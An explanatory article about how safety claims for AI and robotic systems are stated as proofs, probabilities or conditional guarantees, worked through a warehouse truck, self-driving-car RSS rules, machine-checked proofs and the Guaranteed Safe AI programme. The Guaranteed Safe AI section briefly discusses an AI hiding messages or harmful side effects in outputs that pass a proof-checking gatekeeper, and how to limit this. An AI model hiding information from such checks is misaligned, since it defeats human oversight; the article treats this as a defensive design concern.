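# Safety claims for AI systems: proofs, probabilities and conditional guarantees, and who should judge them

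## What a safety claim says, and three ways to state it

A safety claim states that a named system, used in named conditions, will not cause a named harm, or will do so only rarely. Engineers have long made such claims about aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and developers now make them about AI systems, from driverless trucks to general-purpose language models. These claims are often supported by a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the growing role of safety cases in leading AI developers' policies. A safety claim can be stated as a proof, a probability, or a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions.

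The difference began to matter more when Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called mathematical proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A larger group followed with a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, and in 2024 a dispute began over "provably safe" self-driving cars. Developers also publish their own ratings of how risky their models are, and outsiders cannot always tell what a rating is for. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers reported that they could not tell whether a Google DeepMind safety case had supported the release of its Gemini 2.5 model or was a research exercise.

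### The parts of a claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that an unambiguous property stays within limits for a stated duration and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty.

Take a robot truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk, and that has to slow down near them. "The robot is safe" is not yet a claim in this sense. To turn it into one, the maker has to settle five things:

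- The system: which truck, with which sensors, brakes and software, carrying what load.
- The conditions of use. ISO (2023), in its standard for driverless industrial trucks, leaves out the extra hazards of freezers, extreme climates, strong magnetic fields, public roads and areas open to the public. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the US mobile-robot standard as guidance mainly for workplaces where people have had training in working around the robots.
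- The harm. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), the 2020 edition of the ISO truck standard requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. People who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path are out of scope. A buyer who takes "complies with the standard" to mean "will not hit my staff" has misread it.
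- The period: a shift, a year, or until the next software update. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through the case of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. One of the challenges they raise is "capability growth inside the claim window": the agent may become more capable before the claim expires.
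- The confidence: how sure the maker is that the rest holds. TÜV Rheinland lists "performance level d" as the required grade for braking control and for detecting people. Another standard defines the grade, so the letter alone does not give a buyer a failure rate.

Claims about general-purpose AI models tend to be looser. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines such a claim as a published assertion about the safety, controllability or societal-risk mitigation of a highly capable model, where the assertion is likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. This definition identifies claims by their likely use, so whoever makes one still has to specify which property holds, under what conditions and for how long.

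### One robot, three statements

Proving anything about the truck requires three more terms. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A world model is the description of the system's surroundings that a proof or calculation relies on. An assumption is anything the argument takes as true without establishing it.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out a problem very close to the warehouse one. Their specification, which they call passive safety, is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. Their world model contains a robot that drives along arcs and obstacles that may move in any direction, changing their minds at will, up to a top speed V. The robot can brake at a rate of at least b, accelerates at no more than A, and takes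 no longer than a time ε to react. The robot, travelling at speed v, may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its clearance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

and otherwise it can always brake. The opening term is the robot's own braking distance. The middle one is the ground a person can cover while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the reaction delay, during which the robot may still be speeding up and the person may still be closing in.

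Mitsch and colleagues put numbers on the rule "slow down near people". For a robot that can brake and accelerate at 1 m/s² and react within 0.05 seconds, with a clearance of 1.25 metres, they give a top safe speed of 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still and 0.77 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s.

As a proof, the safety claim for the robotic truck is that in every possible run of the model, however oddly people or the truck move, the truck is standing still whenever it touches a person. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a deduction, confirmed this. The model is cautious because it lets people do more than most of them ever will. This is called a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, so that whatever is safe in the model is also safe in reality.

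The proof does not show that the warehouse fits the model. It also does not rule out a person walking into a stopped robot, or the robot stopping where a collision has become unavoidable. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves others enough room to stop. This requires extra assumptions about how hard the others can brake and how quickly they react.

Stated as a probability, the claim might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, trucks of this type hit a person less than once in 10,000 operating hours in warehouses like the test warehouses. The buyer can compare this figure with the accident record of ordinary forklifts. The figure also covers causes that nobody thought to model, such as dust on a sensor, provided they occurred during the trial.

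To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the strike rate is below one per 10,000 hours, the maker needs roughly 30,000 hours without a strike. A 10,000-hour trial is too short because a truck whose true rate is exactly one strike per 10,000 hours, with strikes occurring independently, still has about a 37 per cent chance of completing the trial without one.

The figure also depends on the future resembling the trial. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This suggests that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that could stop being true if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Warehouse staff who have learned that the truck always stops may likewise begin to cut in front of it.

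Stated as a conditional guarantee, the claim is about the buyer's own building. If nobody near the truck moves faster than 1 m/s, the brakes decelerate the truck at 1 m/s² or more, the controller reacts within 0.05 seconds, and the truck has the nearest person's correct position, then the truck will not be moving when it touches anyone. The same proof supports this version, which now states the conditions so that the buyer can check each one.

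Here the checklist shows that most people in the aisle would break the condition just by walking, because an ordinary walking pace is well above 1 m/s. The buyer can ask for a guarantee that covers people moving at 2 m/s, but the formula then lowers the truck's top speed at 1.25 metres to about 0.45 m/s.

A conditional guarantee gives no estimate of how often its conditions hold. Mitsch and colleagues suggest turning the guarantee into a probability by setting the top speed V from measured obstacle speeds, for instance at two standard deviations above the average. If people's speeds follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of encounters, or one in 44, will then involve someone faster than V. The guarantee does not cover those encounters. Many of them would end harmlessly, so 2.3 per cent is an upper limit on the share of encounters that end in harm from this cause, and probably a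 very loose one.

### Testing and proving, chance and doubt

A tester runs the real truck on a real floor, or a simulation of it, and compares what happens with what should happen. As Mitsch and colleagues put it, this can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none, because the result covers only the scenarios tried. A proof covers all the runs of the model, even if there are infinitely many, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. A maker who has a proof therefore still needs tests, but for the narrower job of measuring the brakes, timing the controller and finding out how fast people walk.

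Safety claims involve two kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse because both are expressed as percentages. One is chance in the world. Some fraction of people run in the aisles, and more observation improves the estimate of that fraction. The other is doubt about whether the model is right. Perhaps nobody considered that a pallet could fall off a shelf into the truck's path, and a long record of walking speeds would not reveal that omission.

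Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how doubt about the model carries over into a proved result. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ϵ at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ϵ)ⁿ. The warehouse truck makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, or 72,000 an hour. If ϵ is one in a million, the assurance is about 93 per cent for one hour and about 56 per cent for an eight-hour shift. These are lower limits, and the real chance of harm would be smaller than they imply, since a model can be wrong in ways that hurt nobody. But the assurance falls over the shift even though the proof stays the same, and it depends on ϵ, which someone has to judge because a theorem prover cannot supply it.

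Critics object that the world may be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any AI safety strategy must rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The reply seems right but limited. Writing an assumption down lets an engineer check it, when they might otherwise never have noticed it, but does not make it true.

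### Where a claim can fail

ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. They also distinguish whether the specification meets real needs from whether the system, as built and operated, meets the specification. A safety claim of any form can therefore fail in four ways.

1. The specification is wrong. The truck does exactly what the specification demands and someone still gets hurt, for instance because it stopped dead in front of a worker with a heavy trolley.
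2. The argument is wrong. An engineer who works out the clearance by hand and forgets the reaction delay gets 1.07 metres at 0.77 m/s, where the right answer is 1.25. A theorem prover catches this kind of slip. Arguments in ordinary prose, which make up most of a typical safety case, have no such check.
3. An assumption is false. If a person runs at 2 m/s, a truck travelling at 0.77 m/s needs about 2.1 metres of clearance under the formula, and the rule has let it make do with 1.25.
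4. The deployed system is not the one described. Mitsch and colleagues proved a control method correct, and a programmer can still make mistakes in turning it into code. Staff can also change the truck. TÜV Rheinland gives a limit of 0.3 m/s for certain areas where the detection of people is switched off, so a truck that runs there at full speed with its detection off is no longer the truck in the claim.

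The border between a false assumption and a changed system can blur. Worn brakes are both.

Some of these failures show up while the truck is running. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor, derived by proof from the model, that compares successive sensor readings and commands with what the model allows and triggers a safe response, such as stopping, when they don't match. This helps with false assumptions and faulty code, but not always in time to prevent a collision. Suppose the monitor detects the runner when the truck is moving at 0.77 m/s and the runner is 1.25 metres away, heading straight for it. Even if the brakes take full effect instantly, the truck needs 0.77 seconds to stop. In that time the runner can cover 1.54 metres and the truck another 0.3, so they collide while the truck is still moving.

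## Saying exactly what is claimed: the example of self-driving cars

A warehouse owner can keep most people away from a robot truck, but a self-driving car shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians its maker does not control. Some of them will run into it whatever it does, so anyone who wants to prove that the car is safe first has to decide which crashes count against it.

In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed counting only the crashes for which the car is to blame. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), come with a mathematical proof. In September 2024 a writer on an online forum cited the proof as if it covered all crashes. The writer corrected the text after a reader objected, and the new sentence is more accurate but still not quite true.

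### What counts as blame

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) first rule out the most natural claim, that a car's actions are absolutely safe, meaning that no accident can ever follow from them. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no way to escape if one of them swerves into it. A car could be sure of avoiding this position only by not driving at all.

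They also doubt that test driving could show that self-driving cars are safe enough. They estimate that human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and they think the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take on the order of a billion hours on the road, and the testing would have to start over after every change to the planning software.

So they turn to the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is an attempt to write that duty down as mathematics, starting from five rules:

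1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Never insist on your right of way.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless that would cause a different one.

Under Rule 3, for example, a driver with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction if there is room to stop.

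RSS defines a safe distance for each pair of road users. When the gap drops below it, the situation is dangerous, and one or both of them must make a "proper response", which usually means braking at some minimum rate after a short reaction time. RSS treats sideways distance similarly. If a car drifts over from the next lane, it must stop drifting, and the car that has kept to its lane need only take any evasive action that rule 5 requires.

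Blame then has a simple definition. A road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response.

It follows that a car which always makes the proper response is never to blame. This is true by definition, and a company could write any rules it liked and be blameless under them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need the mathematics to show that their rules are good enough, meaning that nobody would crash if everybody followed them.

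### The safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too. The gap has to be big enough for it to stop in time:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum rate at which it then brakes, and B is the maximum rate at which the front car brakes. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

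Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs up to 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres.

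The proof starts with a car at a safe distance. If the car brakes properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe, it either returns to a safe distance or stops, without having hit anything. The same argument then applies again, for as long as the car drives. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover, both for cars going the same way and for cars meeting head-on. They also proved that the distance is the smallest possible, since with any shorter distance the worst case ends in a collision.

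That leaves no margin if one of the numbers is wrong. Suppose the rear car's brakes are worn, or the road is wet, and it can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs a gap of about 58.8 metres, but its software still assumes 4 m/s² and keeps 40.4. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car is speeding up at that moment, the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s, or about 38 km/h. The theorem still holds, because it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more, but the car is unsafe.

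The safe distance also depends on the front car's braking limit, B. If B were 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance would rise to 45.4 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), an Intel-funded check of RSS, points out that the rear car has no good way of knowing this limit. Better tyres, upgraded brakes or even a driver with a stronger leg can raise it.

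A cautious maker could assume that the car in front might stop instantly, which would increase the following distance from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. The 40.4 metres therefore depends partly on physics and partly on a decision about how much caution to demand.

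Bad roads make that decision much harder. In an example by Koopman and colleagues, one car follows another, both at 25 m/s. The safe distance is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s²). If the rear car is on ice and might brake at only 0.05 g, the safe distance is 695 metres, which nobody would accept in summer.

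Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. Suppose both cars are again doing 20 m/s, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4. The formula gives a negative number, so any gap counts as safe. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car before it reacts, and another 1.1 metres before braking brings it down to the front car's speed. If the gap is less than about 1.9 metres, the cars collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. But that assumption appears in the middle of the proof, so someone who copied only the formula would miss it.

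### What the theorem concludes

The general result, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "Utopia is possible", is that no collisions can occur if all road users comply with the rules. It covers several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

"All road users" includes human drivers and people on foot. "Comply" includes never braking harder than B and never failing to brake at b when required. The theorem also assumes that the car knows the position and speed of everything it can see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and aim to make them rare rather than impossible, so they offer a full guarantee only for the car's planning and a probabilistic one for its sensing.

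On a real road, most other drivers have never heard of RSS. In the single-lane case, a car that follows the rules is still guaranteed not to hit the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than B and does not roll backwards. There is no guarantee that the car behind will keep its distance.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the arrangement as a contract. Each car's proof assumes that the other cars behave responsibly, and in return each car must behave responsibly itself. Hasuo explicitly states that the proof excludes physically possible but far-fetched events, such as a comet bringing the car in front to an instant halt, and calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) calls the basic result "conditional safety".

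Under RSS, there are crashes in which neither of the cars that collide is to blame. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment and reveals a third car standing still in the lane. The follower cannot stop in time, has no room to swerve, and hits the stationary car. The follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a proper distance from whatever was ahead. The car that swerved broke the rules but did not hit anyone, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether to blame it. This does not contradict the theorem, because somebody did break the rules, but it does mean that "not to blame" is a weaker property than it sounds.

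### Pedestrians

RSS treats pedestrians much like vehicles, but with different numbers and with rules about who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for someone standing in the road to set off in any direction. If that person speeds up at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then slows at the same rate, they cover 50 centimetres. The car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person's starting point.

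Using the same parameters, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h. The ordinary stopping calculation gives about 5 metres. Either the 15 is a mistake or it includes a margin that the paper does not explain. An overestimate errs on the side of caution here, but using a theorem prover would have required a justification for the figure.

Where there is a pavement beside a fast road, or a crossing with a red light for pedestrians, cars have priority. A car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there, and drive past at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car is at a safe distance, the car must brake. If they step out closer than that and the car hits them despite doing what it can, the car is not responsible.

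RSS treats children behind parked cars similarly. A driver who assumed the worst about every hidden spot could hardly move, so RSS sets limits on how fast a hidden person or vehicle is assumed to emerge, and lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it.

A parent reading "provably safe" would probably want to know about that assumption.

### "Have" and "cause"

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), the AI risk researcher David Manheim offered self-driving cars as a counterexample to a claim made by some sceptics of the Guaranteed Safe AI programme. They held that proofs are of little use once a system has to deal with the physical world and unpredictable people.

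The plan had several layers. The car's basic software would run on a kernel (the core of an operating system) that engineers had proved free of certain bugs. Engineers would use ordinary reliability methods to estimate how often sensors and mechanical parts fail. RSS would define safe driving. Nobody can yet prove much about the neural networks that do the driving, so a simple, proved program would check their commands and block any that broke the rules. This last idea has a history in control engineering. Hasuo describes a version in which a simple controller takes over from a complicated one when the gap to another car is about to fall below the RSS distance.

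The trouble came from one sentence about RSS. Manheim originally wrote that if other cars follow the law, "and/or" all cars abide by the rules, it is provable that these cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied in the comments that this was a total misrepresentation, and complained of posts that "state such obvious falsehoods as straightforward facts". He gave several examples: the road might be more slippery than the car calculates, the sensors might work while the software misreads the road layout, or an obstacle might force the car off the road for a few metres. He also wrote that RSS did not even mention pedestrians.

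The slippery road alone is enough to show that the sentence is false, because a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² hits the car in front even with perfect sensors.

Habryka's other examples are weaker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count understanding the scene as part of sensing, so they would class misreading the road as a sensing error. They also have a section on places without lanes, such as car parks, and they discuss pedestrians, as Manheim pointed out. Habryka had looked at Mobileye's web pages but had not read the paper in depth. He then called its treatment of pedestrians extremely cursory and made the better objection that the theorem covers only pedestrians who follow the rules, which real ones often don't. He also offered to bet on whether the sentence was true.

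Manheim first defended the sentence by saying that slippery roads and poor braking belonged under the engineering analysis elsewhere in the post. This is fair to the post as a whole, which does mention mechanical failures. But the sentence still named sensors as the only exception, and a reader could easily quote it alone.

Then Manheim conceded the main point and changed "have" to "cause". He also added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps into the road away from a crossing or does something similar that the car cannot dodge, that nobody commits other illegal acts, and that no meteor or lightning strikes. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who thinks that nobody can prove safety in a world that keeps producing new situations, had suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "setting aside". Manheim liked it and added it to the title.

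The edits are an improvement, and they are marked in the text, which is unusually open. But the new sentence has three problems.

Manheim's revision changes more than it needs to. If every other road user complies and nothing freakish happens, the theorem rules out all collisions in the model, so "have" would have been correct once the conditions also covered the car's own brakes and sensors. If the claim is only that the car is not to blame, it needs no conditions about other people's behaviour. Manheim both adds the conditions and limits the claim to blame, so a reader cannot easily tell which change makes the claim correct.

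It still makes an exception only for sensors. A car whose worn brakes keep it from braking at b has failed to make the proper response, so under RSS it is to blame for the crash, even though nothing is wrong with its sensors.

The claim also now includes the words "with some finite and low probability", placed so that, read literally, the guarantee is unlikely to hold. Manheim surely meant a low probability of failure. Even then, he gives no figure for that probability and doesn't specify whether it is per hour, per mile or per car.

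Neither of them raised an older problem, which is that following the law is not the same as following RSS. If a car's proof assumes that the driver ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies when that driver brakes at 9, even if the driver has a good reason and breaks no traffic law. The "and/or" joined the two conditions, but the theorem uses only the one about RSS.

### Harm or blame

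The argument about wording came from a disagreement about what a safe car is. Manheim held that a car is safe if it drives responsibly, since it is impossible to guarantee that nobody will ever get hurt around it. Guaranteeing that would require a system to control everyone else. People do not call a human driver unsafe because a vandal removed a stop sign. Habryka answered that neither of them really cared about responsibility, and that the hope behind provable safety was to show that certain outcomes cannot happen.

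Manheim is right that zero harm is out of reach, as the boxed-in car on the highway shows. A promise about blame has the further advantage that a maker can keep it, because it covers only the conduct of the maker's own car, while avoiding crashes also depends on other people. Blame is also what some readers want to know about. Hasuo notes that uncertainty about liability is a heavy burden on companies that want to sell automated cars, and that RSS gives them a clear standard. An insurer or a court could use that standard too.

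But the impossibility of zero harm does not make blame the right thing to measure. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h on a road where cars have priority, and someone steps off the pavement 15 metres ahead. The car has no room to swerve. It responds in half a second, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the person at about 29 km/h. Had it slowed to 30 km/h on seeing people near the kerb, it would have stopped in about 8.5 metres. RSS lets a car with priority pass at normal speed, so it finds the car blameless in both cases, even though the person is injured only in the first.

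A maker can therefore claim something between "no crashes" and "no crashes that are our fault". It can claim a low rate of injuries, whoever is to blame, which is roughly what crash statistics for driverless fleets are meant to measure. Or it can claim that the car avoids every crash it physically could have avoided from some point on. Rule 5 partly requires this, but only once the situation is already dangerous.

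The word "cause" has a precise meaning only within RSS, where it means failing to make the proper response. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city should have salted. Manheim's corrected sentence uses the everyday word but relies on the technical meaning, so a reader who has not studied RSS will probably read it as a stronger guarantee than it is.

Habryka was right about the original sentence, and the error mattered because most people who ask whether a car is safe are asking about crashes. He went too far in calling RSS "miles away" from a formalization of how to avoid an accident, since it does formalize how to avoid one with at least the car in front. Manheim's broader point, that one can prove something useful about a machine in traffic, still holds, though it is a smaller point than the first version of the sentence suggested.

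### Questions that fix the claim

Answering five questions in the sentence could have avoided most of the trouble. Some are similar to the questions about the warehouse truck, but on a public road other people's behavior also matters, which raises questions of blame and malice.

- Which harm? "Accident" might mean any collision, any injury, or a collision that is the car's fault. The RSS theorem is about collisions between road users. A passenger who gets hurt when the car brakes hard does not count.
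- Caused by whom? The claim should list whose failures it leaves out: other drivers, pedestrians, the car's own brakes, its software, the weather. If it uses a word like "cause" or "blame", it should give the rule that decides who is at fault, and say who chose the numbers in that rule.
- Where? A braking rate of 4 m/s² may be safe to assume on dry tarmac and hopeless on ice. The kind of street matters too, since it settles whether a pedestrian has priority.
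- For how long? The RSS proof has no end date, so the claim has to set one, as it did for the truck.
- Against which adversary? Manheim discusses people who drive at a self-driving car to make it swerve, or who disguise a stop sign so that its cameras miss it, and treats the resulting harm as theirs and not the car's. That works for a claim about blame. A claim about crashes has to include these people or say plainly that it leaves them out.

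With the figures used above, a claim that answers these questions might run as follows. On dry, level road, while following another car in the same lane, this car will not run into the car ahead, provided that:

- it measures the gap and both speeds correctly;
- it responds within 0.5 seconds, and speeds up at no more than 2 m/s² in the meantime;
- its brakes then give at least 4 m/s², and its software keeps to the RSS distance;
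- the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and does not reverse;
- nobody cuts in between them, and nobody has tampered with the car.

The claim lasts until the next brake inspection or software update, whichever comes first.

An engineer could check whether the car meets the conditions this claim places on it, and a regulator could dispute the value of 8. But the claim covers only one manoeuvre. Hasuo points out that RSS needs a separate rule and proof for each kind of driving situation, and that there are a huge number of situations.

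## Stating the claim as a proof

The claim that a car will not run into the one ahead includes a mathematical statement that a collision is impossible if the listed conditions hold. A computer can check a proof of that statement line by line, and AI systems have recently made such proofs much easier to produce. But no proof can show that the conditions match the real car and road, and most of the debate about proofs in AI safety is over how much that matters.

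### From a program to a checked proof

Suppose the maker of the warehouse truck adds a small speed governor. It reads the speed that the navigation software requests and returns that speed or 0.77 m/s, whichever is lower. Proving a claim about the governor takes five steps.

1. An engineer writes the specification in a formal language: for every request, the output is at most 0.77.
2. The engineer gives the proof software a description of the program, including what each of its instructions does.
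3. Someone looks for a proof. Here there are two cases. If the request is above 0.77, the output is 0.77. If it isn't, the request is at most 0.77, and the output equals the request. (Software that runs indefinitely also needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the truck can still stop in the space it has".)
4. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every line follows by a permitted rule.
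5. A person confirms that the accepted theorem is the intended one and that nobody slipped in an extra axiom.

Step 3 is most of the work, and an AI system can do it without anyone having to trust the AI, because a faulty proof fails at step 4. At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way in *AlphaProof Code* when they verified code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines in the proof language Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those are 0.4 per cent of the total, but a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would still need about 260 hours.

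The proof about the governor is correct, but the governor is still dangerous. If the navigation software requests −5, the governor returns −5, which is below the 0.77 limit, and the truck reverses at 5 m/s. The engineer should have limited the speed in both directions.

Step 2 has another fault. The proof treats speeds as real numbers, but computers store them in a format that includes a special value, "not a number", which results from invalid calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater or less than another comes out false. So if the requested speed is "not a number", the test for whether it is above 0.77 comes out false, and the governor passes the request to the motor. A checker with an exact description of the processor's arithmetic would have rejected the second case of the proof.

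### What people still have to trust

The checker is the least worrying part of a machine-checked proof. Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code called the kernel. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean ran them through the checker and expressed full confidence. One reason to accept this, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers.

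A perfect checker can still approve a proof of the wrong theorem. Mereja reports that after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program compared the proof's final statement with the version in Lean's shared mathematics library. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed, in a comment that Anthropic published, that the proof assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians have long agreed on what Fermat's theorem states, but there is no agreed formal statement of "the truck is safe", so a specification of it can be compared only with people's intentions.

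June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on one of the best-known software proofs, warn that developers may feel safer than they are when AI also writes the specification, Inc. Russia reports. Testing the specification is one partial defence. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the DeepMind researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into the Signal code and found that the altered versions violated the expected properties.

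A proof about software also assumes that the chip does what its description says, so an attack on the hardware can succeed even when the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have got into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory over and over until bits flip in neighbouring rows that it has no right to change.

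The world model for a program that only converts files can be short, since it only has to cover which files may arrive and what the operating system does. For a truck, it also has to cover floors, brakes and people.

A well-written claim puts these things next to the theorem. The Ethereum Foundation does this for proofs about SP1, a system that lets one computer show another that it ran a program correctly. It first lists what the reader must trust, including the tools that translate SP1's rules and the official description of the processor into Lean, the wording of the theorems, and any axioms. It then states that, if these are correct, Lean proofs show that "a number of" SP1's rules match the corresponding processor instructions, which is narrower than a proof about the whole of SP1.

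A claim of this kind about a corrected governor might read:

> Lean's kernel has checked that version 1.3 of the governor returns a speed between −0.3 and 0.77 m/s for every possible 64-bit request, including "not a number". This result relies on the kernel being correct and on the processor matching our description of it. We have not proved that the motor runs at the speed the governor returns, or that 0.77 m/s is slow enough.

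### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Ideally, a society would decide on the specification through collective deliberation. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

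Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, defends the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In Ammann's version, a powerful AI only proposes outputs, such as a schedule for a power grid, and never acts on the world directly. A gatekeeper passes an output on only if there is a valid proof that it meets the specification. If there isn't one, a simpler and more trusted controller can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not require anyone to understand how the AI works inside. But the gatekeeper also blocks safe outputs that nobody has managed to prove safe.

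Some critics worry that an AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an output that meets the specification. Ammann would therefore require a further proof that the output is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Over 1,000 requests, that could still total 1,000 bits. A power grid also has many acceptable schedules, so no schedule can be proved to be the only correct one. Ammann allows for a weaker rule that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry.

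Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10:

- Level 0: no quantitative guarantee.
- Levels 1 to 3: tests. Testers improvise them at level 1, use a standard set at level 2, and fill in templates at random at level 3.
- Levels 4 and 5: fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating inputs that might make the system fail. At level 5 the tool also looks at the system's internal states.
- Levels 6 and 7: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 7 it begins where trouble seems most likely.
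- Level 8: the same search, with a formula for how much it has left to cover after a finite time.
- Level 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, so that the true probability is never higher, relative to the world model. A proof that the probability is zero belongs here.
- Level 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check.

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Suppose a controller has 10,000 possible inputs, and a tester has seen no failures so far. At level 7 the tester knows only that every input will be tested eventually. At level 8 the tester knows that 4,000 have been tested, so at most 6,000 can be bad. If all inputs are equally likely in use, the tester can already guarantee that the chance of failure on the next one is at most 60 per cent, although that is a very high limit.

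Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, without going to level 10, because a few hundred lines of checking code can verify a proof that no human could read.

Their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is looser than their own standard for strong guarantees. It allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, which belong at levels 6 and 7, and requires a conservative world model only "if feasible". A developer could meet the definition without being able to say how likely the system is to fail this year. The levels also apply only to the verifier. World models have a separate scale, on which level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data. A level 9 proof about such a simulator would be valid, but it would rest on premises that nobody has examined.

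### Always, at most, and eventually

Ammann distinguishes several things that a verifier might prove. A yes-or-no proof shows that something always or never happens in the model, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time. A proven bound limits a quantity, such as by showing that the chance of a subsystem getting hotter than 15°C while it operates is at most 1 per cent. A proof of convergence shows that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough.

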